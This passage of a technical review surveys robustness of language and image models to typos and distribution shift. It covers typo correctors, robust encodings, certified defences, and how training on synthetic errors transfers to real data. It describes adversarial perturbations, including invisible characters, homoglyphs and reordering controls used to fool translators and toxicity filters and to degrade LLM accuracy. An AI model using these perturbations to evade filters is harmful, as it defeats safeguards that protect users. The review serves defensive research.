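| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

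Training on random typos removed most of the damage from matching noise in Belinkov and Bisk's translators, but it did not help at all here, where the attacker picks the most damaging typos it can find. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the retrained classifiers did not generalise to attacks on words that had not been attacked in training.

The most accurate recogniser was not the most robust. With the second recogniser as a fallback, it got 6.9% of words wrong on heavily misspelled text, compared with 10.6% when unknown words became "a". Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

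sensitivity = (number of different outputs the attacker can produce) / (number of edits the attacker can try)

If a hundred misspellings of a word lead to thirty different outputs, the sensitivity is 30%, and the attacker has thirty chances to find one that fools the classifier. For BERT, which treats every string of letters differently, average sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. A corrector that makes predictable mistakes can therefore be a better defence than one that makes fewer but more varied ones.

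Substituting a neutral word for unknown words also removes correctly spelled words outside the recogniser's vocabulary. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this reduced accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, partly because it changed the names of people and companies. Passing unknown words through unchanged did not reduce accuracy on clean text, and accuracy was still 81.5% after two edits. The best fallback therefore depends on the task, though this test used only 200 examples.

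### Undoing changes that nobody can see

A computer stores text as code numbers, and different sequences of numbers can look the same on a screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this to attack translators, toxicity filters and other language systems in four ways:

- Invisible characters draw nothing on the screen, but the model receives them.
- Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a".
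- Reordering uses control characters, intended for mixing scripts such as Arabic and English, to display letters in a different order from the stored one.
- Deletion adds a letter followed by a backspace character that removes it from view.

A single change of this kind noticeably harmed vulnerable models, and three were enough to break most of them.

Here a defender can often recover the original text exactly, because it is what the reader sees. A program can strip out invisible characters, carry out the deletions and put the letters into their displayed order. Homoglyphs are harder because Unicode, the standard list of characters, is so large. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) notes that the Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters meant to look identical and another of characters that people often confuse. Ordinary Unicode normalisation merges different encodings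 of the same accented letter but leaves lookalike Latin and Cyrillic letters distinct, so it is not enough.

Even these rules can damage ordinary text if a developer applies them everywhere. Removing invisible characters can break Persian spelling, which uses one to keep certain letters from joining, and changing every Cyrillic "a" to a Latin one will corrupt Russian text.

Boucher and colleagues also tested a general defence, which draws the text as an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. On an English-French translator, this stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most homoglyph attacks. But it lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread ordinary letters.

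Large language models still need this kind of cleaning. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every character of school maths problems, as a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. With one invisible character after each original character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and with three it fell to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell much less, from 94.4% to 88.5% and then to 70.6%. But all the inserted characters came from a set of 256, so a student who knew the trick could delete them with a line of code.

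*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots recognise many homoglyphs but not all, so some still work as perturbations. Most popular models failed to recognise one variant of the digit 7 that people could read easily.

### Does a corrector still help a large language model?

A separate spelling corrector is probably not worth adding to a strong current model to handle ordinary English typos. The model can already handle many of them, and a corrector can change words that were right.

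*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied how models recover from deleted, replaced or misspelled input. Small transformers trained only on clean sequences learned to recover from such errors, so the ability doesn't depend on seeing noise in training. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), larger models kept more of their accuracy as typos accumulated, though none kept all of it.

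A corrector can easily do more harm than good. In the film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues used, about 5% of the test words never occurred in the recogniser's training reviews. The version that replaces unknown words with "a" would remove nearly all of these, even when they were spelled correctly. In Reddit comments, which contain about two spelling errors per hundred words, this rough calculation implies that the corrector would remove more correct words than there were typos to repair.

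Correctors based on language models have a far larger vocabulary, but they also make harmful changes. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) tests how well they turn informal spellings into standard ones. Their most common error was choosing the wrong replacement, followed by changing words that needed no change. To limit harmful changes in scanned documents, *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) uses a language model to propose corrections and a separate step to decide which to accept. The earlier results it reviews are mixed, with useful gains in English in one study but none in Finnish.

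Korean is hard for spelling correctors because it combines letters, called jamo, into square syllable blocks. One wrong key can produce a different valid syllable or break a block into loose letters. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added such errors to exam questions. Errors in a quarter of the syllables lowered the accuracy of a model with 7.8 billion parameters by up to ten points.

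Lee and Lee also tried a Korean correction system on the misspelled questions. It fixed some simple errors and left others uncorrected, but it turned a question about accounting information into a fluent question about information in general. That is worse than a typo because the language model then has no sign that anything is missing. They conclude that correcting the text first is not a stable solution.

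Asking the model to restore the text can work better, since the original input remains in its context. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to remove the invisible characters before solving the problem, its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.8%. With its reasoning mode off, the same instruction raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. Neither the instruction nor the example helped much against three invisible characters per letter, where accuracy stayed below 10%.

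Restoration takes extra computation, so it helps to know which inputs need it. Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier to detect typos from the model's internal state. Given a misspelled question and a clean one, it rated the misspelled one more suspicious at least 90% of the time on average, even for a kind of typo absent from its training. They then turned on step-by-step reasoning only for suspicious questions, which kept a substantial part of the benefit of reasoning with a fraction of the computation. A similar classifier by Garg and Beck predicts from the first part of the network whether the model will fail on a corrupted prompt. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

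A specialised corrector may still be the better choice when the noise is unusual. *KeySense* (2026) decodes ten-finger typing on touchscreens, where fingers often land on the wrong key. Its small language model, trained for this task, did much better than carefully designed decoders based on the probability formula above. General models with seven or eight billion parameters did poorly on it without such training.

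### Giving a word and its typos the same code

A classifier may not need the exact word that a corrector tries to recover. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) instead sorts words into groups and gives each group one code. A typo gets the code of the most common word that could have produced it. If every typo of a word gets the same code as the word itself, those typos can't affect the classifier.

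Groups that are too large erase differences between words, but if groups are too small, a typo can move a word from one group to another. Jones and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between stability, which means that typos don't change a word's code, and fidelity, which means that different words keep different codes. In their example with the words "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt", "aut" could be a typo of either "at" or "aunt", so those two words are both completely stable only if they share a code.

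To see the trade-off in numbers, suppose that "at" makes up 60% of the occurrences of these words, "about" 30%, "aunt" 6%, "abrupt" 3% and "abet" 1%. One can measure instability as the average number of codes that a word and its typos can reach. For fidelity, each word starts as a separate point, each group's code is the average of its words weighted by how common they are, and the loss is

Σ over words w of (frequency of w) · (distance from w to its code)²

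The loss is zero if every word has its own code and large if common words share one.

| Grouping | Average number of codes | Fidelity loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five words together | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| "at", "aunt", "abet" / "about", "abrupt" | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| Every word on its own | 1.12 | 0 |

Two groups are almost as stable as one, because only the rare word "abet" has typos that could also come from a word in the other group. For example, "abot" could also be a typo of "about". Jones and colleagues add the two costs, giving fidelity a weight of 0.3 and stability 0.7. The totals for the three rows are 0.86, 0.76 and 0.78, so the middle grouping is best. Their algorithm starts with every word in its own group and keeps merging the two groups that lower the total most, until no merger lowers it.

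They grouped the 100,000 most common English words in this way and trained BERT on the codes. The attacker could now put one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. But most sentences have fewer than nine possible codings, so a computer can usually check them all and calculate exactly how often the classifier classifies a sentence correctly under every permitted attack.

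These are averages over six language tasks:

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| BERT with the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The 71.3 figure is exact, but the other three come from a limited search, and a better search could only lower them. The table also shows how the word recogniser performed when the attacker went beyond the one or two typos its designers had considered.

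The encodings lower accuracy on clean text by ten points. By these averages, they do better overall than plain BERT only when attacks make up more than about 13% of inputs, assuming the rest are clean. A spam filter may well face that many attacks, but a system that sorts customer letters probably doesn't.

Robust encodings also protect only against the typos their designers listed. The guarantee doesn't cover a changed first letter or two typos in one word. To handle arbitrary reordering of a word's inner letters, the designers had to build a separate version, which reached 81.4% under attack, compared with 15.7% for ordinary BERT.

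The same idea is harder to apply to synonyms. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered giving one code to all words linked by a chain of similar words. Out of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have shared one code, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Letters or bytes instead of tokens

A newer way to change the representation is to remove the tokenizer. Byte-level language models read text as the bytes a computer stores, usually one per English letter, so a typo changes a few bytes rather than breaking a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Jain and colleagues mention the less drastic option of keeping the tokenizer but splitting words randomly during training, so that the model gets used to seeing the same spelling in different pieces.

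How much a byte-level model could gain depends on how much of the harm comes from the tokens. Zhuo and colleagues tested this by giving ordinary models correctly spelled maths problems with every character as a separate token:

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |

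The largest Qwen model lost less than three points, although its normal training includes hardly any text in this form. Broken tokens alone therefore seem to be a minor problem for large models but a serious one for small ones. A byte-level design would presumably help small models most, but it can't restore information that a typo has destroyed. The test also used tokenised models with letters as input, so it provides only indirect evidence about models trained on bytes from the start.

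In another test, tokenization mattered much more. Putting one visible letter "A" after every character reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%, lower than putting two after each did. The tokenizer had merged many of the added letters with their neighbours, and the anomaly disappeared when Zhuo and colleagues forced every character into its own token. A byte-level model can't have this particular problem because it has no tokenizer to merge the letters.

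But reading letters does not defend against an attacker. Pruthi and colleagues compared classifiers of similar design that read either whole words or single letters. One edit chosen by an attacker reduced the word-based classifier's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% and the letter-based classifier's from 70.3% to 32.6%. Reading letters makes a model more sensitive because each misspelling gives it a different input instead of the same unknown word. These were small networks from 2019, but byte-level models also distinguish every spelling.

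### Proof by interval bounds

A certificate is a proof that a model gives the same answer for every change in a stated set. Checking the changes one by one is usually impossible. Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace each word of a film review with any of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review 10³¹ versions.

They used interval bound propagation, a method from computer vision. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, instead of running each version through the network.

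Suppose that a classifier reads "great film", that an attacker may replace "great" with "good" and "film" with "movie", and that each word's embedding has only two numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| great | 4 | 2 |
| good | 3 | 1 |
| film | 1 | 1 |
| movie | 1 | 2 |

1. Find the range of each number for each position. The first word gives 3 to 4 and 1 to 2. The second gives exactly 1, and 1 to 2.
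2. Carry the ranges through the network. If it begins by adding the two embeddings, the sums lie between 4 and 5 and between 2 and 4.
3. Compute the range of the output. Let the score be 2 × (first sum) − (second sum) − 1, with a positive score meaning a positive review. The lowest possible value is 2 × 4 − 4 − 1 = 3, and the highest is 2 × 5 − 2 − 1 = 7.

The lowest score is above zero, so every version of the review is certain to get the right label. For a layer with weights a, constant b, and inputs between l and u, the general rule is

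lowest output = ½ a·(l + u) + b − ½ |a|·(u − l)

and the highest output has a plus sign before the last term. If a layer then turns negative numbers into zeros, one simply does this to both ends of the range.

The bounds are valid but wider than necessary. The four real versions of the review have scores between 4 and 6. A score of 3 would require a word with the first number of "good" and the second number of "great", and no such word exists. If the constant were −4.5 instead of −1, all four versions would still have positive scores, but the lower bound would be −0.5, so the proof would fail.

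In a deep network, this error grows from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to have narrow bounds, by minimising

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper bound on the loss)

where κ sets how much the bound counts. They began with tiny ranges around the original words and widened them during training. These are the results for a network with sliding filters on reviews from IMDB, a film website:

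| Training | Accuracy under a search for bad substitutions | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random substitutions | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The true accuracy against the worst substitutions lies between the two columns, so we know it almost exactly for the last model. Certifying a thousand reviews took five seconds, while the search for bad substitutions took over three hours. But training took two to four times as long, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

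*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same method to replaced letters. Jones and colleagues compared its result on short film reviews with that of their own method, robust encodings. Interval bound propagation had a certified accuracy of 74.9% against three replaced letters, while robust encodings reached 80.7% against a typo in every word, including added and dropped letters.

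*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds become too loose to be useful on BERT, because their width grows exponentially with the number of layers. BERT is far smaller than today's language models, so proofs that rely on these bounds are hardly practical for them.

### Proof by voting

Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes the input slightly, the altered copies come from a slightly different distribution. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is t, the share of votes for any answer can change by at most t, so an answer with more than ½ + t of the votes keeps its majority.

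For example, suppose the defender replaces "good" at random with "good", "great", "fine" or "nice", and "great" with "good", "great", "fine" or "super". The two words share three of their four equally likely replacements, so t is 0.25. If 90% of the copies of a review containing "good" are classified as positive, at least 65% must still be classified as positive after an attacker changes "good" to "great".

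If the attacker can change three such words, the two distributions share only (3/4)³, or about 42%, of their probability. Then t is 0.58 and the guaranteed share falls to 32%, which is too low for this simple argument to prove anything. The defender can use longer lists that overlap more, but this makes the copies noisier. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that an earlier smoothing method called SAFER had to link many unrelated words in this way. This gave SAFER some robustness but lowered its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

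Voting has the advantage of working with any classifier. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that this includes models that read word pieces, which interval methods could not handle. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* applies the random noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of to the words, and reports certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

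Smoothing can require hundreds of model runs for each input, which takes a lot of compute with a large language model. Its proof also holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%, because the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. The simple vote works only with a fixed set of possible answers. Two translations of a sentence may both be correct without sharing a word, so there may be no majority to certify.

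Both kinds of proof depend on the list of permitted changes. A certificate against synonym substitutions doesn't cover typos. If the list wrongly treats "now" as a substitute for "not", a certified model is guaranteed to make the same prediction with either word.

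## Do defences against local shifts help against global ones?

Specific defences are worth the effort only if no more general defence works as well. If training on typos also prepared a model for new topics, or training on new topics also made it robust to typos, there would be little reason to treat local and global shifts separately, as Michel argued researchers should.

In most experiments, defences against local shifts have made little difference under global ones. They tend to help when the global shift includes changes like those in the training data. They can hurt performance when they make a model rely more on features that the global shift removes.

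### From made-up typos to real ones

Belinkov and Bisk found that a translator trained on scrambled words and keyboard typos did hardly any better on real misspellings. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues found in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) that training on a different mixture of synthetic errors did help. They trained a Transformer that builds each source word from its letters. About 60% of the training words stayed clean, and the rest were split equally among four errors: a deleted letter, an inserted letter, a replaced letter, and a swap of two neighbouring letters. They drew new errors on every pass through the data.

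For the test, they used real misspellings, collected much as Belinkov and Bisk had done. These are some of the BLEU scores for translation into English:

| Source language | Words misspelled | Ordinary training | Training with synthetic errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | None | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |
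| French | None | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | None | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 |

At the heaviest German setting, misspellings lowered the ordinary model's score by 21.7 points. Training on synthetic errors recovered half of that loss and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.67 points. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech.

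The gain depended on which errors the training mixture included. The next table gives German scores at the heaviest setting, where the model scored 12.49 with no errors in its training data and 23.34 with all four kinds.

| Error | Only this error in training | The other three without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Replacement | 11.99 | 20.23 |
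| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion mattered most by either measure. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, so the letter filters must learn to handle letters in unexpected places. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic errors included neither deletions nor insertions. Replacing letters hurt slightly on its own but added three points in the mixture. Part of the mixture's advantage may come from having errors in 40% of the words, compared with 10% for a single kind of error.

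The results so far show transfer from one local shift to another. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested the same kind of training on the Reddit comments in MTNT, without adding any errors to them. It had essentially no effect: BLEU went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. They argue that misspellings make up only a small part of what separates Reddit from ordinary text. The comments also contain new words and names, foreign terms, unusual grammar and emoticons. Many of the odd spellings are deliberate and far from the standard form, such as "catho" for "catholique", and training on random one-letter errors won't prepare a model for those. They call the finding preliminary because they hadn't tried many ways of adding noise.

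The Reddit result is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because the English comments had only about two spelling errors per hundred words, which left the defence little to repair. In the German test, where misspelling was the only problem and affected 2.4% of words, the same training gained just 0.22 BLEU points. In French, with 3.3% of words misspelled, it gained 1.15. Even a defence that handled Reddit's typos perfectly would therefore hardly change the BLEU score. The experiment does show that a developer translating Reddit comments shouldn't expect much from training on typos.

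### What else is wrong with Reddit

Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, set out to collect comments that differ from the text translation systems usually learn from. They first discarded comments with links, comments by bots, and comments in the wrong language. In English and French, they kept only comments with at least one word that never occurs in a large body of clean text. They also required at least one line to which a language model trained on clean text assigned a lower probability than it did to about 99% of clean sentences. Then they removed the strangest comments, such as pictures made of characters, and the least strange ones.

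Professional translators translated a random sample of the remaining comments. Michel and Neubig checked about a thousand sentence pairs by hand for each test set and kept the others for training, 36,058 from English to French and 19,161 from French to English. Because they selected for oddity, the comments in the dataset probably contain more errors than everyday Reddit comments do.

They then counted several kinds of noise per hundred words:

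| Text | Spelling errors | Grammar errors | Emojis | Profanities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English news | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| English Reddit | 2.18 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| French news | 2.78 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French Reddit | 4.60 | 1.46 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The French spelling figures are too high because the checker, Microsoft Word, seems to have counted names as errors. The counts also omit unusual usage that a spell checker can't detect, such as the word "sub" in its Reddit sense.

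Michel and Neubig trained translators on parliamentary proceedings and news commentary and tested them on the comments. According to the thesis, these models used "do not" and "That is" too often in English, and "don't" and "I'm" too rarely. In French they used the formal "votre" too often and the informal "tu" too rarely. These are mistakes of style that training on typos would not correct, which supports the explanation from Karpukhin and colleagues.

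Training on actual Reddit comments worked much better. One extra pass through the MTNT training data raised BLEU from 21.77 to 29.73 for English to French and from 23.27 to 30.29 for French to English. With far fewer training pairs, BLEU rose from 9.02 to 12.45 for English to Japanese and from 6.65 to 9.82 for Japanese to English. Unlike training on typos, this remedy required paying translators for tens of thousands of labelled examples from the test distribution.

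The adapted models still failed on very noisy sentences. In one French comment, the writer misses sulking in the underground ("faire la gueule dans le métro"). The original model's translation began "I do not know what is going on in the metro", and the adapted model's began "I do not want to be in the metro". The French has no spelling mistakes, so the problem is the idiom. Another comment lists religious holidays and ends with the writer saying they are "pas catho" (not Catholic). The adapted model garbled the holidays and left "catho" untranslated, although it kept the negation.

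Michel and Neubig concluded that noisy text should be treated separately, not just as another domain to adapt to. If so, fixing the global shift doesn't fully fix the local one. But their evidence is a few example sentences, and they didn't measure how many of the remaining errors came from misspelled words. A controlled test would compare the adapted model's translations of the same comments with and without their typos.

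### Translators that improved on both

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four translation systems. OPUS is a family of small models, each trained on one language pair, and its English-French model has 233 million parameters. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and covers 202 languages. Tower is a language model with 7 billion parameters, adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an OpenAI model of undisclosed size. None of the three open systems (OPUS, NLLB and Tower) was trained specifically for robustness.

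The table gives English-to-French results in COMET, which uses a neural network to score a translation against the source and a reference. The third column estimates how many points a translator would lose if every word had two letters swapped.

| Translator | Clean text | Loss from swaps | Reddit | Reddit after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS | 87.74 | 71.02 | 77.51 | 79.37 |
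| NLLB | 88.11 | 21.81 | 79.20 | 80.85 |
| Tower | 88.79 | 18.70 | 80.65 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | 4.46 | 81.33 | Not tested |

The translators that cope better with swaps also do better on Reddit, but their gains on Reddit are much smaller. From OPUS to GPT-3.5, the loss from swaps shrinks by 94%, while the Reddit score rises by 3.8 points. GPT-3.5 also scores 1.1 points higher on clean text, so part of the Reddit gain may be unrelated to robustness. Four systems are too few to tell whether resistance to typos contributed at all, since a larger model trained on more text has also seen more slang. Fine-tuning OPUS on Reddit comments raised its Reddit score slightly above NLLB's, although ordinary OPUS loses more than three times as much to swaps as NLLB does.

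Size alone doesn't explain the difference in robustness. Peters and Martins tested two more multilingual models, a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters and an older model, M2M, with 1.2 billion. The smaller NLLB was about as robust to swaps as the large one, while M2M was nearly as vulnerable as OPUS.

They also came close to running the missing controlled test, using Twitter posts that people had rewritten by hand in standard spelling. About 7% of the English words were nonstandard. Each post's topic and style stay mostly the same, so the difference between the two versions is largely a local shift. For English to German, translations of the original posts scored lower on an automatic metric than translations of the cleaned ones, by 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. The models that were more robust to artificial typos were therefore also more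 robust to real informal spelling, so the small gains on Reddit are probably because Reddit is difficult for other reasons.

Some defences against typos make translations of Reddit comments worse. Peters and Martins put a spelling corrector in front of each translator. When at least half the words contained swaps or other artificial errors, their better corrector, a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, raised the OPUS score by more than 40 points. On the Reddit comments, the same corrector lowered every translator's score by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

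The effect of correction varied a good deal around the average. With Tower as the translator, correction improved 29.2% of the Reddit translations and worsened 34.5%. A simpler corrector improved 9.4% and worsened 23.8%. Even always picking the best of the three versions (uncorrected, or corrected by either program) would have given OPUS a score of only 78.65, less than fine-tuning achieved. On artificial typos, correction slightly lowered GPT-3.5's scores, which counts against the view that typos always need a specific remedy.

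### Robustness or just accuracy?

Research on images has tested transfer on a much larger scale, mostly with classifiers trained on ImageNet. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images, for example with noise, simulated fog or adversarial perturbations, and natural if the photographs are unaltered. Synthetic shifts are nearly all local, while most of the natural shifts they tested are global, such as a new set of photographs collected in a different way.

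A model can do better under a shift simply because it is a better model. Suppose one classifier scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second wins on the shifted test but loses 14 points on the way, compared with 5 for the first. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues defined

effective robustness = (accuracy on the shifted test) − β(accuracy on the standard test)

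where β is the accuracy on the shifted test that one would expect from an ordinary model. They estimated β from 78 models trained without any special defence. For ImageNetV2, a later attempt to repeat the collection of the original test set, the two accuracies of these models lie almost exactly on a line once the axes have been rescaled.

Effective robustness can be misleading by itself, because a defence may lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. They therefore added a second measure:

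relative robustness = (accuracy on the shifted test with the defence) − (accuracy on it without the defence)

A useful defence should have a positive score on both, and few did.

Models with high effective robustness to synthetic shifts should also have it for natural shifts if robustness carries over from one to the other. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Many defences that worked well against the synthetic shifts had no effect on robustness to the new photographs.

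Taori and colleagues looked at individual corruptions as well as the average, and found that robustness to brightness changes or blur predicted robustness to new datasets better than robustness to most other corruptions did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images were not much more robust to new datasets. So accuracy on a corruption can be a useful sign that a model is robust, even if training on that corruption doesn't make models robust. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural corruptions much better than others. It recommends considering how many categories a selection covers, how evenly it covers them, and how many corruptions it includes.

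Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, but its effect was small and unreliable. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, and one model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, the amount of data changed the accuracy but not the effective robustness, so variety may matter more than quantity. Similarly, *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites a finding that CLIP, a later model with a very large training set, owes its high robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data.

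### Blur, paintings and French shops

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed an early version of these conclusions. They collected new kinds of test image and tried several ways of distorting the training images. AugMix combines simple operations such as shifting an image and reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment randomly alters a neural network built to compress or sharpen images, then passes the training image through it, which leaves the image distorted but still recognisable.

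One test used a thousand photographs that were blurry to begin with, and every method that helped against artificial corruptions helped here too. Blur is a local shift whether a camera or a program causes it, so this matches the translation results, in which training on artificial typos prepared a model for real ones. Robustness to synthetic shifts can therefore transfer to natural ones. Transfer from local to global shifts is harder, and the results were mixed.

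The next table gives error rates, so lower is better. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of objects that appeared only in photographs in the models' training data. In the storefront task, models trained on pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico identify the type of business in a street photograph.

| Training | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Storefronts, North America | Storefronts, France |
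| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Artistic styles | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

Distorting the training images clearly reduced the error on renditions, by up to 10.7 points, and left the error on photographs about the same. On images from France, three of the four methods slightly increased the error, and AugMix's improvement was hardly larger than its improvement on images from the region used for training.

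Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the difference to texture. Ordinary classifiers depend heavily on texture, which both paintings and these distortions change. French shops differ from American ones in their architecture and design, and none of the distortions resemble those differences.

The explanation also fits the idea that locality is a matter of degree. The shift to ImageNet-R is partly local because a program can redraw a photograph in the style of a painting without changing what it shows, whereas no such program can turn an American pharmacy into a French one. Taori and colleagues later analysed ImageNet-R with their own measures and agreed that it was an exception. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

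But even when a shift can be described as a simple transformation, training on that transformation may not help much. In a fourth dataset, of clothing, Hendrycks and colleagues varied how large each item appeared, how much of it was hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. The average score fell from 77.6 on familiar kinds of picture to 55.1 on the others, and no method raised the second score by more than its gain on familiar pictures would explain. One method deletes random rectangles from the training images, which is an obvious defence against hidden clothing. It raised the score on heavily hidden items from 41.2 to 42.6, while training on artistic styles, which has no obvious connection with the problem, raised it to 43.2. A grey rectangle over a shirt is evidently a poor imitation of an arm or a bag in front of it.

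On artificial corruptions, a model trained with two specific defences, DeepAugment and AugMix, was more robust than models given a general one, training on a thousand times as many labelled images. This is some of the best evidence for Michel's stronger claim, because the general defence did worse. Neither DeepAugment nor AugMix includes the test corruptions, so the result can't be explained by training on them.

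The ranking changed on ImageNet-R. Training on a billion Instagram images cut a larger model's error from 57.5% to 24.2%, far more than any distortion did. But Instagram is full of drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-R may not have been a shift for that model. Pretraining the smaller model on ten times the usual data, without that advantage, lowered its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

### When adversarial training backfires

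Defending a classifier against adversarial perturbations also gives it some protection against other small changes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that making a classifier more robust to the worst perturbations of limited ‖δ‖₂ provably makes it more robust to random noise. The survey also points out that the distances used to define adversarial examples don't capture natural shifts, so the proof doesn't extend to those shifts.

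Neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to people, are about the closest natural equivalent to a small perturbation. Taori and colleagues had models classify a frame, then looked for each model's worst mistake among the frames around it. On two sets of videos, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7, meaning they were less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary models, because adversarial training had lowered their standard accuracy.

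Adversarial training has had mixed results on ImageNet-R. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained model had an error rate of 68.6%, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary model. In the analysis by Taori and colleagues, a different adversarially trained model, with extra layers for removing noise, was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. So adversarial training can help or harm on the same global shift, depending on how much it lowers accuracy on unshifted images.

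In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found a reason to expect defences against local shifts to do harm under certain global shifts. They distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious ones, which tend to occur with it. For a ship, the hull would be a core feature and the water a spurious one.

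Their argument uses a linear model, which predicts y by multiplying each feature of x by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker with budget ε can raise the squared error of such a model to exactly

(|y − θ·x| + ε·‖θ‖\*)²

Here θ contains the weights, and ‖θ‖\* measures how far the attacker can move the output per unit of budget. Its formula depends on which norm of δ is limited. If the limit is on ‖δ‖₂, ‖θ‖\* is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the limit is on ‖δ‖∞, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and if the limit is on ‖δ‖₁, it is the largest of those absolute values.

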